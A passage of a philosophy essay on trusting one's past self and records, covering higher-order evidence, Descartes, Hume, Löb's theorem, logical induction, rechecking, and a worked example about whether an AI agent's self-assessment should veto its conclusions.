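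Mary and the detective who shielded Green also fabricated records, which the past self in the model cannot do. When a past self can do that, the present self has to be suspicious of what he finds as well as of what he fails to remember. He can't safely trust even unwelcome records, because people sometimes want to think worse of their prospects, as Bénabou and Tirole point out. A student who needs only to pass an examination may play down his earlier good marks, for fear that he would stop working if he took them seriously. The woman who wrote "They are crooks" likewise had a use for an unwelcome belief. Before she decides how far to discount the note, she needs to know in which direction her past self wanted to shift her beliefs.

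## Checking past reasoning with a mind that may itself be affected

The woman with the note about the firm has to work out what her past self wanted, using the same mind that her past self was trying to influence. If her past self only wrote a misleading note, she can judge it as she would anyone else's. But if her year at the firm also left her too ready to believe the worst of employers, she may find the note convincing for the same reason she wrote it.

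A review can fail simply because the old bias is still there. If the prejudiced detective still dislikes Plum when he rereads the clues at fifty, he will find them as damning as he did at thirty. Interference can also target the review itself. Suppose the hypnotised detective had also asked the hypnotist to make every argument for Plum's innocence seem feeble to him. He could later reopen the case in good faith, hear both sides, and end up even more certain that Plum did it.

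### Descartes on proofs no longer in view

In the fifth of his *Meditations* (1641), René Descartes considers the proof that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles. While he attends to the proof, he cannot help believing the theorem. Later, when he remembers only that he clearly saw it was true, he can doubt it. He reasons that nature may have made him sometimes go wrong even about what seems most evident, and he remembers being certain of things he later judged false.

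Descartes's remedy is to prove that God exists and is not a deceiver. Such a God would not have given him a mind that errs about what it perceives clearly and distinctly. He thinks he can then be certain of the theorem just by remembering that he once perceived it clearly, because God's honesty applied when he went through the proof and still applies when he recalls it.

Antoine Arnauld objected that Descartes's argument was circular. Descartes is sure that his clear perceptions are true because God exists, but he is sure of God's existence only because he clearly perceives it. Descartes replied by distinguishing what he perceives clearly now from what he remembers having perceived clearly. While he attends to the proof of God's existence, he needs no guarantee for it. He needs the guarantee only for conclusions whose proofs he has stopped thinking about.

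This answers Arnauld only while Descartes has the proof of God in mind. When he turns to geometry, God's existence becomes one more thing he remembers having proved. He can go through the proof again whenever he begins to doubt, but this helps only if the proof is short enough to take in at once. The argument in the Third Meditation runs for many pages, although the Fifth offers a much shorter one.

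The guarantee also covers what Descartes perceived clearly, but not his memory of having perceived it clearly. According to Frans Burman, a student who interviewed him in 1648, Descartes answered this worry by saying that people should test for themselves whether they have good memories, and use written notes if in doubt. This is good advice for someone who merely forgets things, but it was a written note that misled Mary about her meeting.

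A more serious problem is that Descartes trusts whatever he cannot doubt while attending to it. After the hypnotist primes him against Plum's defence, the detective wrongly believes that the defence is feeble and cannot doubt this while attending to it.

### Hume's checks on checks

David Hume raised a more general difficulty in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739, section 1.4.1). The rules of arithmetic are certain, but people make mistakes in applying them, so anyone who has done a sum should allow for the chance that he got it wrong. To do this he has to judge his own reliability with the same fallible mind, so he should allow for the chance that this judgment is mistaken too, and so on without end. Hume claimed that each new doubt must weaken the original belief, even when the check comes out in its favour. He concluded that no confidence should be left, since nothing finite can survive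 an endless series of reductions.

Hume did not think that anyone could live by this argument. He thought that nature makes people judge just as it makes them breathe, and that the mind soon stops following such remote reflections. But if it were true that every further doubt must lower people's confidence, the argument would still show that their confidence was unreasonable.

Suppose a clerk thinks he gets nine sums in ten right, and is therefore 90 per cent confident of the total he has just reached. He may then wonder whether he has misjudged his reliability. If he thinks the true figure is as likely to be 95 per cent as 85, the average is still 90, so his confidence should stay the same. He may also doubt that the two figures are equally likely, but this makes no difference unless he has some reason to favour one of them. His confidence should fall only if he suspects that he overestimates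 his reliability.

The clerk's sum can be right even if one of his checks is wrong. Hume's claim seems plausible if we overlook this and multiply the clerk's confidence in the sum by his confidence in each successive check. If each figure is 90 per cent, the product falls below 10 per cent after 22 steps, but that is the chance that the sum and all the checks are right. Endless reductions also need not reach zero. If each doubt is a tenth the size of the one before, the clerk's confidence is 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.999 and so on, which never falls below 0.89.

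Hume is right about the first step. Someone who starts out certain can only become less confident, and he should when he remembers that he makes mistakes. After that, a check can raise or lower his confidence, depending on the result. Suppose an equally reliable friend adds up the same column separately and gets the same total. If there is a 1 in 10 chance that two people who both go wrong make the same mistake, the clerk's credence should rise to about 99.9 per cent. Hume himself remarks that a mathematician grows more confident of a proof each time he goes over it, and more confident still when his friends approve.

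The regress still applies to the source of the clerk's 90 per cent. He probably got that figure by checking old sums with the same arithmetic, so he would have missed any mistake he makes habitually. Averaging shows that repeated doubt need not destroy his confidence, but not that he was entitled to that much confidence initially.

### The pilot and the drugged coffee

Hume's doubts apply to everyone all the time. Philosophers have recently paid more attention to people who get specific evidence that their thinking may have gone wrong. This is called *higher-order evidence*, which is evidence about whether one's reasoning was sound rather than about the question itself.

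In *Lucky to be rational*, Elga (2008) describes a pilot who does some tricky calculations and becomes confident that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She then notices that she is flying high enough to be at risk of hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs judgment. People with hypoxia often feel perfectly well, and some feel more confident than usual. Elga thinks the pilot should become much less confident of her calculations, even if the altitude has not affected her and the calculations are flawless.

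In a note, Elga assumes for simplicity that hypoxia does not interfere with the pilot's reasoning about how to respond to the news. This makes the example much easier than the case of someone who may also be unable to check her own reasoning reliably. A real pilot might notice the altitude, consider whether she was thinking clearly, and wrongly conclude with great confidence that she was.

In *Higher-Order Evidence*, Christensen (2010) imagines volunteering for an experiment on a drug that ruins people's ability to solve simple logic puzzles. It affects 80 per cent of people, who almost always give wrong answers and notice nothing unusual. He drinks a coffee while reading the consent form, and the experimenters then ask him, as a practice question, what must be true if all bulls are fierce and Ferdinand is not a fierce bull. He becomes extremely confident that Ferdinand is not a bull. When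 the experimenters tell him that the drug was in the coffee, his confidence drops dramatically. On those figures, it should fall to about 20 per cent, even though his answer follows from the premises by elementary logic.

This evidence is unusual because its significance depends on who is thinking. A friend who knows everything that Christensen knows, including that he drank the drug, has no reason to doubt her own answer to the puzzle. Likewise, if the detective learns that someone drugged him on the night he solved the case but he still has the clues, he can work through them again while sober, and the news has no bearing on his new reasoning. If he has only the diary entry, he is relying on a conclusion he reached while drugged.

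Christensen argues that even a perfect reasoner would have to respond to evidence that her reasoning is impaired. She might have excellent but misleading evidence that she had taken a drug that made false claims seem clearly and distinctly true. The fact that her logic is perfect would not justify ignoring this evidence, but respecting it means doubting a conclusion that she fully understands and that really does follow. Skipper, in *Higher-Order Evidence and the Normativity of Logic*, similarly argues that ideal rationality cannot require certainty about all logical facts, because this may conflict with the requirement to fit one's beliefs to the evidence. Christensen's example is also a problem for Descartes, because the feeling of perceiving something clearly cannot reassure a person who has reason to think a drug is producing it.

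### Failing one's standards and acquiring new ones

Elga holds that the pilot should lose confidence because she has evidence that she broke her own standards for reasoning. He contrasts her with a scholar whose standards have an arbitrary origin. The scholar tosses a coin to choose between Harvard and Oxford, goes to Oxford, and comes to accept the distinction between analytic truths, which are true because of their meaning alone, and synthetic ones. He then learns that at Harvard, where W. V. Quine's arguments against the distinction were influential, he would have rejected it on the same evidence.

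If both universities teach the same standards but students at each accept the local experts' arguments too readily, the scholar should become less confident, since he has probably accepted arguments that are bad by his own standards. If the universities instead teach different standards and students apply them perfectly, Elga thinks the scholar has no special reason to doubt his conclusion, even if the coin toss unsettles him. He may still worry that his standards could be wrong, but that worry applies to everyone, whether or not they tossed a coin, and Elga doesn't try to answer it.

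In Elga's example, parents tossed a coin to decide which of their infant twins would get a treatment that made arguments for God's existence seem more persuasive. Jill got it, and her brother got the opposite treatment. If nobody could reasonably stand by a judgment while believing that a coin toss had determined how they would make it, Jill could never reasonably learn what her parents did, even from a film of it, because whatever she concluded after watching would also be a product of the treatment. Elga finds this absurd, so he concludes that people may sometimes stand by their judgments and consider themselves lucky.

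He does not extend this to appearances. If Jill learned that a coin toss the night before had decided whether to put her brain in a vat and feed it her usual experiences, she could not reasonably say that she had been lucky and was not in the vat. She can step back from how things look and ask how far to trust it, as people do when they put on tinted glasses, but she can't step back from all her judgments at once, because she would need some of them to assess the rest.

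The present self can ask how far to trust a diary entry or an apparent memory, because these are more like appearances, but standards are harder to examine. Nick, the creationist who planned his own conversion, ended up reasoning well by the standards he acquired. On Elga's view, learning about the plan should make him less confident only if it suggests that he fell short of those standards. This is uncomfortable, because the most thorough interference then gives its victim the least reason for doubt. But Jill's case suggests that the alternative is worse, since nobody could then reasonably discover that anything had shaped their standards.

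### Independence and three responses

If the pilot may use her fuel calculation to decide whether she has hypoxia, she can dismiss the warning. She can rely on the calculation to establish that she has enough fuel, see that this matches her conclusion, and infer that her reasoning must be working. Christensen's *Independence* principle (2011) rules this out. When a person assesses a challenge to one of her beliefs, she must not rely on the reasoning that led to that belief. The pilot should instead ask how often people miscalculate at that altitude.

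For the same reason, the detective cannot use Plum's guilt as evidence that his past self wasn't prejudiced if his only reason for thinking Plum guilty is the verdict that the prejudice may have produced. He can still use his personnel file or a colleague's recollections. But the more of his reasoning he suspects, the more Independence requires him to set aside. If he suspects all of it, he has nothing left with which to assess the suspicion.

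Independence restricts how the pilot may assess the warning. Philosophers also disagree about what she should believe once she has accepted it. In *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, Agolli (2026) distinguishes three responses. Suppose the pilot's calculation was correct, but she accepts the misleading warning.

On *defeat views*, the warning removes her justification, so she should give up her belief about the fuel. On the *right-reason view*, which Michael Titelbaum defends, nobody can be rationally mistaken about what rationality requires. Her belief was well supported, so she should instead give up the judgment that it was not. On *level-splitting views*, which Maria Lasonen-Aarnio and Weatherson have defended, she may rationally keep both the belief and the judgment that it is unjustified, because her figures support the belief and the warning supports the judgment. Philosophers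 call this combination *epistemic akrasia*, by analogy with acting against one's better judgment.

The right-reason view treats people differently according to how they actually reasoned, much as the preservation account did. If the careful detective and the prejudiced one receive the same warning, the careful one should keep his verdict and the prejudiced one should drop his. This may be correct, but neither man can use it to decide what to do, because each thinks he reasoned well.

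The main objection to level-splitting is that it seems to let people dismiss any warning. Someone who believes it was Plum, and also believes that his evidence does not support this, can conclude that his evidence happens to be misleading. He could do the same with the next warning. Independence forbids this sort of reasoning.

Lasonen-Aarnio accepts that people who ignore credible warnings are open to criticism, even when their beliefs remain justified. Such warnings are usually right, so people who habitually ignore them will do worse over time than those who heed them. The best habit would be to ignore only the misleading ones, but she thinks people cannot normally acquire it, because they would have to be sensitive to errors they had failed to notice.

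### Agolli's thousand warnings

In his paper on AI agents, Agolli questions that last step. He imagines an agent that examines some software and correctly concludes that the software has a security flaw. A reliable evaluator finds no particular mistake but warns that investigations of this type usually go wrong. The agent's *self-assessment*, Agolli's term for the part that judges whether its conclusions are justified, accepts the warning. Designers may be tempted to build in a *veto*, so that the agent drops any conclusion its self-assessment rejects.

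He tests the veto on 1,000 conclusions that have all received such a warning. The reasoning was bad in 900 cases and sound in 100. Keeping a soundly reasoned conclusion earns one point, keeping a badly reasoned one loses a point, and dropping a conclusion scores nothing. An agent that drops them all scores 0, and one that keeps them all scores −800. If these were the only options, the agent should drop every conclusion.

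Suppose the agent also has an internal signal, which is present for 95 per cent of sound conclusions and 5 per cent of bad ones. If it keeps only the conclusions with the signal, it keeps 95 sound ones and 45 bad ones, and scores 50. The self-assessment cannot use this signal, but it has its own separate check and approves a conclusion only when that check is favourable.

| Signal | Separate check | Sound | Bad | What the agent does | Self-assessment |
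|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Favourable | 38 | 1 | Keeps the conclusion | Approves |
| Present | Unfavourable | 57 | 44 | Keeps the conclusion | Rejects |
| Absent | Favourable | 2 | 19 | Drops the conclusion | Approves |
| Absent | Unfavourable | 3 | 836 | Drops the conclusion | Rejects |

The self-assessment is right in 920 of the 1,000 cases, but in most of those it rejects a bad conclusion that the agent would have dropped anyway. The veto changes the outcome only in the 101 cases where the agent would keep a conclusion that the self-assessment rejects, and the self-assessment is wrong in 57 of them. Imposing the veto would therefore lower the agent's score from 50 to 37.

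The self-assessment's objections are still useful. Suppose the agent must decide whether to report each conclusion it has kept, and that it gains one point for a correct report, loses one for a wrong report, and loses 0.2 points each time it verifies a conclusion first. Reporting the 101 disputed conclusions without verification would earn 13 points, while verifying them all first would earn 36.8. For the 39 conclusions that the self-assessment approved, verification would lower the score from 37 to 30.2. The agent does best if it keeps the disputed conclusions but verifies them before reporting.

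Agolli also shows that the conflict alone cannot settle whether to trust the agent's judgment or its self-assessment. He compares two groups of 1,000 warned conclusions. In each group, 100 are sound, and the agent keeps 140 that the self-assessment rejects. The pattern of conflict is therefore the same, but 95 of the 140 are sound in the first group and only 45 in the second. If the score is the number of sound conclusions kept minus the number of unsound ones, giving the self-assessment a veto would lower it from 50 to 0 in the first group and raise it from −50 to 0 in the second.

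The argument depends on two premises. First, the process that keeps or drops conclusions must respond to a signal that tracks sound reasoning, even after a credible warning. Second, the self-assessment must have no access to that signal or to the agent's record of being right when it holds firm. If the self-assessment included that record, it would support the conclusions the agent keeps, and the conflict would disappear.

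Agolli does not claim that any existing system meets both conditions. He cites Orgad and colleagues, who found that a classifier reading a language model's internal states could tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones better than the model itself could when asked. In one test the classifier scored 0.85 and the model 0.74, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. This finding concerns only whether answers are correct, and no study has yet measured whether the reasoning behind them was sound.

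His arithmetic is right, and it shows that obeying a generally reliable critic can be a mistake. But the result depends heavily on the figures. If the signal were present in 11 per cent of the bad cases instead of 5, an agent that followed it would keep 99 bad conclusions and 95 sound ones, and would do worse than one that dropped every conclusion.

Agolli says his argument would apply equally to a person who met the two conditions. A detective with a stubborn hunch might qualify, if his hunches had survived criticism mainly when they were well founded. But he would need outside records to show this, because the warning calls into question his own feeling that the hunch is sound. The argument is also of little use against interference, because someone who can plant a conclusion can also plant a signal to protect it. The hypnotised detective has a strong conviction that resists criticism because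 the hypnotist gave it to him.

### What a system can prove about its own proofs

The pilot and the detective might have reasoned badly, but mathematical logic limits self-trust even for a reasoner who never makes a mistake. For example, a mathematician might accept only what follows by fixed rules from a fixed set of axioms. In her notebook she finds the entry "I have proved X", without the proof. To conclude X from the entry alone, she must be able to prove the principle that if she has proved X, then X is true.

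Martin Löb answered it in 1955 with a theorem about any formal system with enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs. If such a system proves "if X is provable in this system, then X is true", it also proves X. It therefore cannot prove that statement for any X that it does not already prove. The proof starts by assuming that the system proves □X → X, where □X means "the system has a proof of X".

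1. By a method due to Kurt Gödel, one can construct a sentence L that is provably equivalent to "if □L, then X".
2. If the system had a proof of L, it could derive □L → X from it. It could also prove □L, by verifying the proof it had. It would then have a proof of X. The system can carry out this reasoning about itself, so it proves □L → □X.
3. Combining this with the assumption, it proves □L → X.
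4. But that is equivalent to L, so it proves L.
5. Since it has a proof of L, it can also prove □L.
6. From lines 3 and 5, it proves X.

So even if the mathematician adds the notebook entry "X is provable" to her axioms, she can derive X only if she could have derived it without the entry. If the notebook also contains the proof, she can go through it again, but then she is relying on the proof, not the record.

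*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) mentions the special case in which X is a contradiction. A sufficiently strong system that proves "if this system proves a contradiction, the contradiction is true" is inconsistent, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. A stronger system can prove a weaker one consistent, as standard set theory does for arithmetic, but the same limit applies to proving its own consistency.

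A human mathematician can trust the proofs in her notebook because its entries have nearly always turned out to be right. That record is ordinary evidence of her reliability, and it gives her high confidence without a proof. Löb's theorem only prevents a reasoner's own rules of proof from supplying this trust without such evidence, and this limit has nothing to do with forgetting or bias.

### Trusting later beliefs

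*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a reasoner that has a weaker kind of trust in itself. A *logical inductor* is a computable process that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them every day, while a slower process produces theorems one after another. The probabilities work like market prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, and the reasoner will buy or sell shares at a price equal to its current probability for that statement. Roughly, no efficient trading strategy may be able to make unlimited profits from the reasoner while risking only a limited loss.

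Everything else follows from that requirement. For instance, a logical inductor based on standard arithmetic becomes nearly certain that no proof up to any given computable length, however long, leads to a contradiction. It never becomes certain that arithmetic is consistent in general. It also comes to trust its later probabilities. Very roughly,

P(X now, given that P(X later) > p) ≥ p, approximately.

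If the reasoner supposes that it will later be more than 95 per cent confident of a statement, it becomes at least about 95 per cent confident of it now. The precise version has to allow for sentences such as "I will later give this sentence a probability below 50 per cent". If the reasoner supposes that it will later give that sentence a probability of 50 per cent or more, it should conclude that the sentence is false rather than adopt that probability. The theorem avoids this problem by slightly blurring the information the reasoner gets about its later probabilities.

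This is close to van Fraassen's Reflection principle, which also concerns an earlier self deferring to a later one. The later reasoner has seen more theorems and had longer to think, so its earlier self has good reason to defer to it. The detective with the diary needs a reason to defer to his earlier self, who knew things he no longer knows, and the self-trust theorem does not supply one. The results also hold only in the long run, with no useful bound on how long that is.

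A result more relevant to interference is Garrabrant and colleagues' proof that a logical inductor remains one even if someone changes its probabilities on a finite number of days. It might be wrongly certain for a while that one axiom of geometry follows from the others, but it will eventually correct the error because it keeps receiving theorems from a separate process that the changes did not affect. The hypnotised detective could recover in the same way if new evidence about the murder kept reaching him and the hypnotist had not also changed how he would judge it.

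### Checks that a suspect mind can still use

The pilot can radio a controller on the ground and ask him to redo the calculation, since her altitude is no reason to doubt his arithmetic. But she still has to hear and understand his answer, and hypoxia may affect that as well as her own arithmetic.

Such a check can still be quite useful. Suppose she now thinks the chance that she has enough fuel is no more than 50 per cent, and the controller is right 95 per cent of the time. Suppose also that she may be so confused that she would hear "enough" whatever he said.

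| Chance that she would hear "enough" regardless | Credence that she has enough, if she hears "enough" | Credence that she has enough, if she hears "not enough" |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 5% |
| 20% | 80% | 5% |
| 50% | 65% | 5% |

As with planted traces, only the reassuring answers lose value, because her confusion biases her in only one direction. The same applies to the detective whom the hypnotist primed to find Plum's defence feeble. He learns very little if he finds it feeble, but he should take it very seriously if it troubles him despite the hypnosis. A person can use a check this way only if he knows which way his mind is likely to err and has left himself some means of carrying out the check.

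A very thorough past self could have corrupted every check, but it is difficult to have good grounds for believing this. The pilot doubts her arithmetic because she trusts her reading of the altimeter, her memory of what she learned about hypoxia, and her inference from the two. The detective who finds a hypnotist's receipt has to trust his eyes and his understanding of what receipts are for. If either concluded that none of their thinking was reliable, they would also have to doubt the reasoning that led them to that conclusion.

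Believing that one's own opinions are mostly wrong raises a related difficulty. Christensen takes an example from Andy Egan and Elga, in which Professor X, a geologist, looks at Professor Z's record and finds that Z is usually wrong about geology. She can reasonably believe this until she discovers that she is Professor Z. She then has evidence against her own geological opinions, and she should revise them until she no longer expects them to be mostly wrong. This difficulty doesn't arise for past opinions, which a person can go on believing were mostly wrong.

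Hume had anticipated the reply that an argument against reason has to use reason, but he denied that it settles the matter in reason's favour. He thought that as the sceptical argument weakens reason, it weakens itself equally, until neither has any force left. So a person who uses this reply to reject total suspicion has not shown that her mind is sound, since the hypnotised detective could give the same argument. She has shown that a particular suspicion needs particular grounds, and that she has to keep trusting those grounds for as long as she holds the suspicion. If the pilot came to distrust the altimeter and her memory as much as her arithmetic, she would no longer have any special reason to think she was short of oxygen, although she might still be.

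## What to do when the past self cannot be trusted

The prejudiced detective and the detective who shielded Green both left the entry "It was Plum", and each may discover at fifty that he should not have trusted it. They need different remedies, because reviewing the old reasons may correct the first detective's bias but is little use to the second, whose entry was a lie.

### Conclusions reached with weaker guards

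Suppose the prejudiced detective has got over his dislike of Plum, and the police have kept the clues. He can re-examine them while guarding against bias, though this might take him a week. Reading them fairly will not be enough, because he was already biased when he collected them. At thirty, he photographed the mud on Plum's boots and ignored the mud on Green's. He can allow for this as Salow's juror allows for a prosecutor, by asking whether the evidence is more damning than he would expect if a hostile investigator had collected it and Plum were innocent.

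If the clues are gone, he can only discount the conclusion, as when he corrected an old credence of 0.9 to 0.7. Discounting can be as harmful as trusting too much, even though it is quick and looks cautious. On the squared measure of inaccuracy, lowering the credence to 0.7 when the clues warranted 0.9 raises his expected inaccuracy by 0.04, the same amount as leaving it at 0.9 when they warranted only 0.7. A person who discounts all her old opinions to be safe will therefore lose accuracy wherever her past self was more reliable than she supposes.

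Palmira, in *Higher-Order Evidence and the Duty to Double-Check*, argues that anyone who gets evidence that their reasoning was unsound ought to double-check it. Palmira uses this duty to explain why that person may not simply keep the belief, whereas other philosophers say that the evidence has defeated the justification for it. The proposal fits the detective with the storeroom, but it fits less well if he has burned his notes and so has nothing to check, or if nobody cares any longer who killed the victim. In those cases, it seems he need only discount his earlier conclusion.

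### Conclusions that may be planted

If the detective who shielded Green filled the storeroom with invented clues, searching it won't help him. He should first ask who stood to gain from his believing that Plum did it. Green did, and so did the detective himself, because he had to testify and is a hopeless liar. He should therefore doubt the clues that point to Plum, but not any that point to Green.

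However, motives are easy to find afterwards. Plum's heirs and rivals also gained from the verdict, and any detective gains from closing a case. The question is useful only if the detective can show that his past self had the motive at the time and the opportunity to act on it. Evidence of a definite act, such as burning the notes, is even better.

He must also find the other beliefs he has based on the conclusion. In ten years of believing that Plum was guilty, he may have concluded that Plum's housekeeper lied when she gave him an alibi, and that a colleague who doubted the verdict was a poor judge of evidence. If he gives up only his belief about Plum, these other beliefs will soon lead him back to it. For example, if he still thinks the housekeeper lied, he will conclude that Plum had no alibi and was probably guilty. He should ask what else supports each belief. Dates can help, because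 beliefs he held before he wrote the entry cannot rest on it. But he has forgotten the grounds for many of his beliefs, so he will probably give up some that had good support of their own.

The best remedy is evidence that the past self could not have influenced. Mary, who wrote the wrong date in her appointment book, can get this with a two-minute call to the organiser. The detective might need to find the coroner's report and the housekeeper, who may have died or may have her own reasons for lying. His enquiries could also warn Green. The woman who wrote "They are crooks" could ask her former colleagues about the firm, but the ones she kept in touch with may be people her past self chose because they agreed with her.

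### When rechecking is worth the trouble

A check is worth making if the chance of a mistake, multiplied by the harm of acting on it, exceeds the trouble of checking. Woodard (2022), in *Why Double-Check?*, describes a man called LeBron who believes his train to Manhattan leaves from platform A, although it may have moved to platform B. If the wrong train would delay him by 40 minutes and asking would take one, he should ask whenever the chance that he is wrong is above 1 in 40.

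The value of further checks falls quickly. *Checking Again* (Friedman 2019) describes someone who turns off the stove after breakfast and then keeps going back to make sure. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the stove is still on, each check is wrong one time in a hundred, and leaving the stove on would cause 1,000 minutes of trouble. Suppose also that every check so far has found the stove off.

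| Check | Chance beforehand that the stove is on | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5% | about 50 minutes |
| Second | about 1 in 1,900 | about 32 seconds |
| Third | about 1 in 186,000 | about 0.3 seconds |

If each check takes a minute, only the first is worthwhile. These figures also assume that the checks go wrong independently, so they don't apply to reading the same dial twice. If the dial is broken, the second reading is worth nothing.

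Friedman thinks wasted time is not the only thing wrong with endless checking. Her most interesting case is a person whose evidence improves at every step. He looks at the dial, feels the burner, asks a neighbour to look, and then sends a friend because he has begun to doubt the neighbour. Friedman argues that he goes wrong, though it is hard to see how collecting more and better evidence could be a mistake.

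1. To recheck something is to inquire again into a question one had already settled.
2. Anyone who is inquiring into a question has suspended judgment about it.
3. Some evidence is good enough to justify belief but still allows a person to suspend judgment, so a single double-check may be perfectly reasonable.
4. Other evidence is too good to allow this. Someone who has just left Joe on the sofa to fetch some snacks cannot reasonably be agnostic about whether he is at the party.
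5. A person whose evidence keeps improving will eventually reach that point, and can then go on checking only by suspending judgment without justification.

She adds that this objection applies only to asking the question, not to learning more. If the building's superintendent happens to phone and mention that the stove is off, it is fine to listen.

Woodard rejects the second step. Riley, a student, solves an equation, gets x = 15, and checks the answer by substituting it back into the equation. Woodard thinks Riley still knows the answer while checking it. People who know something can still want to be certain of it, to know that they know it, or to make their confidence more likely to last. Woodard objects that, on a view like Friedman's, careful students would give up their knowledge whenever they checked their work, while careless students would keep theirs. Weatherson (2024), in *Inquiry*,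 also thinks it can be reasonable to inquire into what one already knows, because a person may deliberately set some of her knowledge aside while inquiring.

Woodard agrees with Friedman that repeated checking becomes irrational at some point, so they would give much the same advice about the stove. They differ more over a long review of old beliefs. If a detective spends a month re-examining an ordinary case, having no opinion about it in the meantime would be inconvenient, and Woodard's account lets him keep the one he has. When he suspects a plant, however, he has good reason to suspend judgment as Friedman describes, because if he keeps believing that Plum is guilty, he may judge the housekeeper's story by whether it fits that belief.

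The detective needs an independent check, like the one in another of Woodard's examples. Scientists who had found dense bodies in blood platelets with a light microscope looked for them again with an electron microscope. The two instruments work by different physical processes, so a fault in one was unlikely to show up in the other. Reading the same diary ten times is like looking ten times through one microscope. Woodard also distinguishes real checking from going through the motions, as when a woman who is certain she bought cinema tickets looks up the receipt to calm an anxious friend. The detective does something similar if he rereads the file only so he can tell his chief he did.

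It is less clear whether a person who knows something can ever be *required* to check it. In Jessica Brown's example, a surgeon knows from her notes that the left kidney is diseased, but she should still look at the chart before removing it. Woodard is sympathetic to the idea that knowers can be required to check but does not endorse it, since the surgeon's duty may come from her job rather than from a rule about belief. A detective about to testify against Plum has a similar duty, whatever its source.

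### The cost of general distrust

Someone who has caught her past self in one deception may be tempted to check everything. *On Defecting On Yourself* describes this state of mind, in which a person treats all her earlier preparations as a stranger's work. It feels conscientious, but it makes her underestimate how well she prepared. The essay compares it to testing every meal for poison. Testing three meals a day for fifty years, at two minutes each, would take her about 76 days. She can't easily test one meal and then stop, because tomorrow she will have the same reason to test again. According to the essay, the only stable policies are to worry always or never.

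That conclusion is too strong, because she can adopt a conditional policy. She might test a meal only when it smells odd or the cook has a grudge against her. Similarly, she could recheck an old conclusion only when her past self had a motive to mislead her, a record that ought to exist is missing, or the conclusion conflicts with outside evidence.

Checking a sample can also save her a lot of work. Suppose the woman has 200 notes from her year at the firm. If she checks 20 and finds six false, her best estimate is that about 30 per cent of the others are false, although the true figure could easily be 20 or 40. She should choose the notes at random, because a past self who planted falsehoods probably put them where they were hardest to check. She should also sample the notes about the managers separately from those about the canteen, because she had no reason to lie about the canteen.

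### Reading one's own argument as someone else's

A person may review her own reasoning honestly and still judge it too leniently because it is hers. Trouche, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2016) tested this in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, using the trick behind the choice-blindness experiments. People solved a series of short reasoning problems and wrote an argument for each answer. They then judged what they took to be other people's arguments about the same problems. On one problem, the researchers attributed a different answer to the participant and presented the participant's own argument as someone else's.

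Some participants noticed that the argument they were judging was their own. Of those who did not, 56 per cent in one experiment and 58 per cent in another rejected the argument, which they had written a little earlier. They were more likely to reject it if their original answer was wrong than if it was right. So they were better at telling good arguments from bad ones when they thought the arguments were someone else's, and not just harsher towards all of them.

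The experiments may exaggerate the effect. Participants wrongly believed they had given a different answer, so some may have rejected the argument out of loyalty to that answer. The percentages also leave out everyone who noticed the trick. But loyalty alone would not explain why people rejected the bad arguments more often than the good ones.

This suggests that rereading one's own work, even with the best intentions, is a weak check. A reviewer would do better to give her argument to a friend without saying who wrote it, or to have the friend mix it with arguments for other answers and return them all to her later. Forgetting can also help, because if she finds an unsigned argument and does not recognise it as her own, she may criticise it more fairly than she could have on the day she wrote it.

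This is a remedy for poor reasoning. It does little against a plant, and Mary left no argument to criticise at all.

### Decisions made by an earlier self

People pass on decisions as well as beliefs to their later selves. The woman might have written "Don't go back there" instead of "They are crooks". A decision is a conclusion about what to do, and she can forget her reasons for it as easily as her reasons for a belief.

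In *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor*, Ferrero (2010) argues that past decisions have authority because they let people divide the work of deliberation between different times. He borrows from Joseph Raz the idea of an *exclusionary reason*, a reason to disregard certain other reasons. When the firm telephones to offer the woman a job, she need not weigh the salary against the strain again. She can act on her decision alone, provided she is warranted in thinking she would decide the same way if she reconsidered.

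She might decide differently today merely because she is flustered, so Ferrero refines the condition. Assuming that her record of the decision is accurate, she may follow it if:

1. her past self had no disqualifying defect, such as irrationality or weakness of will;
2. she is not in a better position to decide now than she was then;
3. her past self decided from the cares, values and preferences that she has now;
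4. she can reasonably expect that she would reach the same decision again if she deliberated in conditions as good as the earlier ones, free of any irrationality that affects her today.

The third condition applies to decisions but not to ordinary beliefs. If the woman used to care most about a quiet life and now cares most about supporting her children, her past decision no longer reflects her priorities, even if she reasoned well at the time. But this change gives her no reason to doubt that the managers are crooks.

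Ferrero contrasts decisions with the devices people use to manage later selves they expect to be reluctant, such as staking their reputation on going through with a plan. Such a device adds a reason to act that has nothing to do with the plan's merits. That reason keeps its force even if the person comes to see that the plan was a mistake, whereas she can simply drop a decision. Ferrero also warns that a person who never questions her past decisions becomes the instrument of her past self, even if that self was not trying to manipulate her. She has to stay alert for obvious signs that a decision was unsound.

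Mary could have recorded her decision in June by writing, "Meeting on 10 September. I've decided not to go, because it will be two hours of recriminations." In September she could then have followed that decision or reconsidered it. With the false date, she cannot reconsider the decision because she does not know she made one.

Edward Hinchman thinks that the authority of past decisions rests on a person's trust in herself. In *Trust and Will*, he argues that she cannot trust an earlier self she judges unworthy of trust, but can trust one without first judging it worthy. Ferrero accepts that people rely on trustworthy past selves, but objects that this does not explain what makes a past self trustworthy. He seems right that an explanation is needed, and his four conditions supply one. Hinchman's account is closer to how people usually behave, since few check whether their earlier self was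 trustworthy before doing what they planned the night before. Ferrero allows for this too, because he thinks people are normally entitled to accept their past decisions by default. Once someone has real evidence that her past self was misleading her, neither account lets her follow the decision without further thought.

Hinchman, in *What on Earth Was I Thinking?*, also connects this trust with regret. He discusses Gregory Kavka's puzzle about a billionaire who will pay a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight, intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin causes a day or two of illness, and the money arrives in the morning whether or not the person later drinks the toxin. Most people think she cannot form the intention, because she can see that by noon she will have no reason to drink. On Hinchman's account, she would have to foresee regretting that she had trusted her own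 intention. She could earn the money by planting in herself the false belief that the billionaire pays only people who drink, but Kavka's rules exclude ignorance and obvious irrationality.

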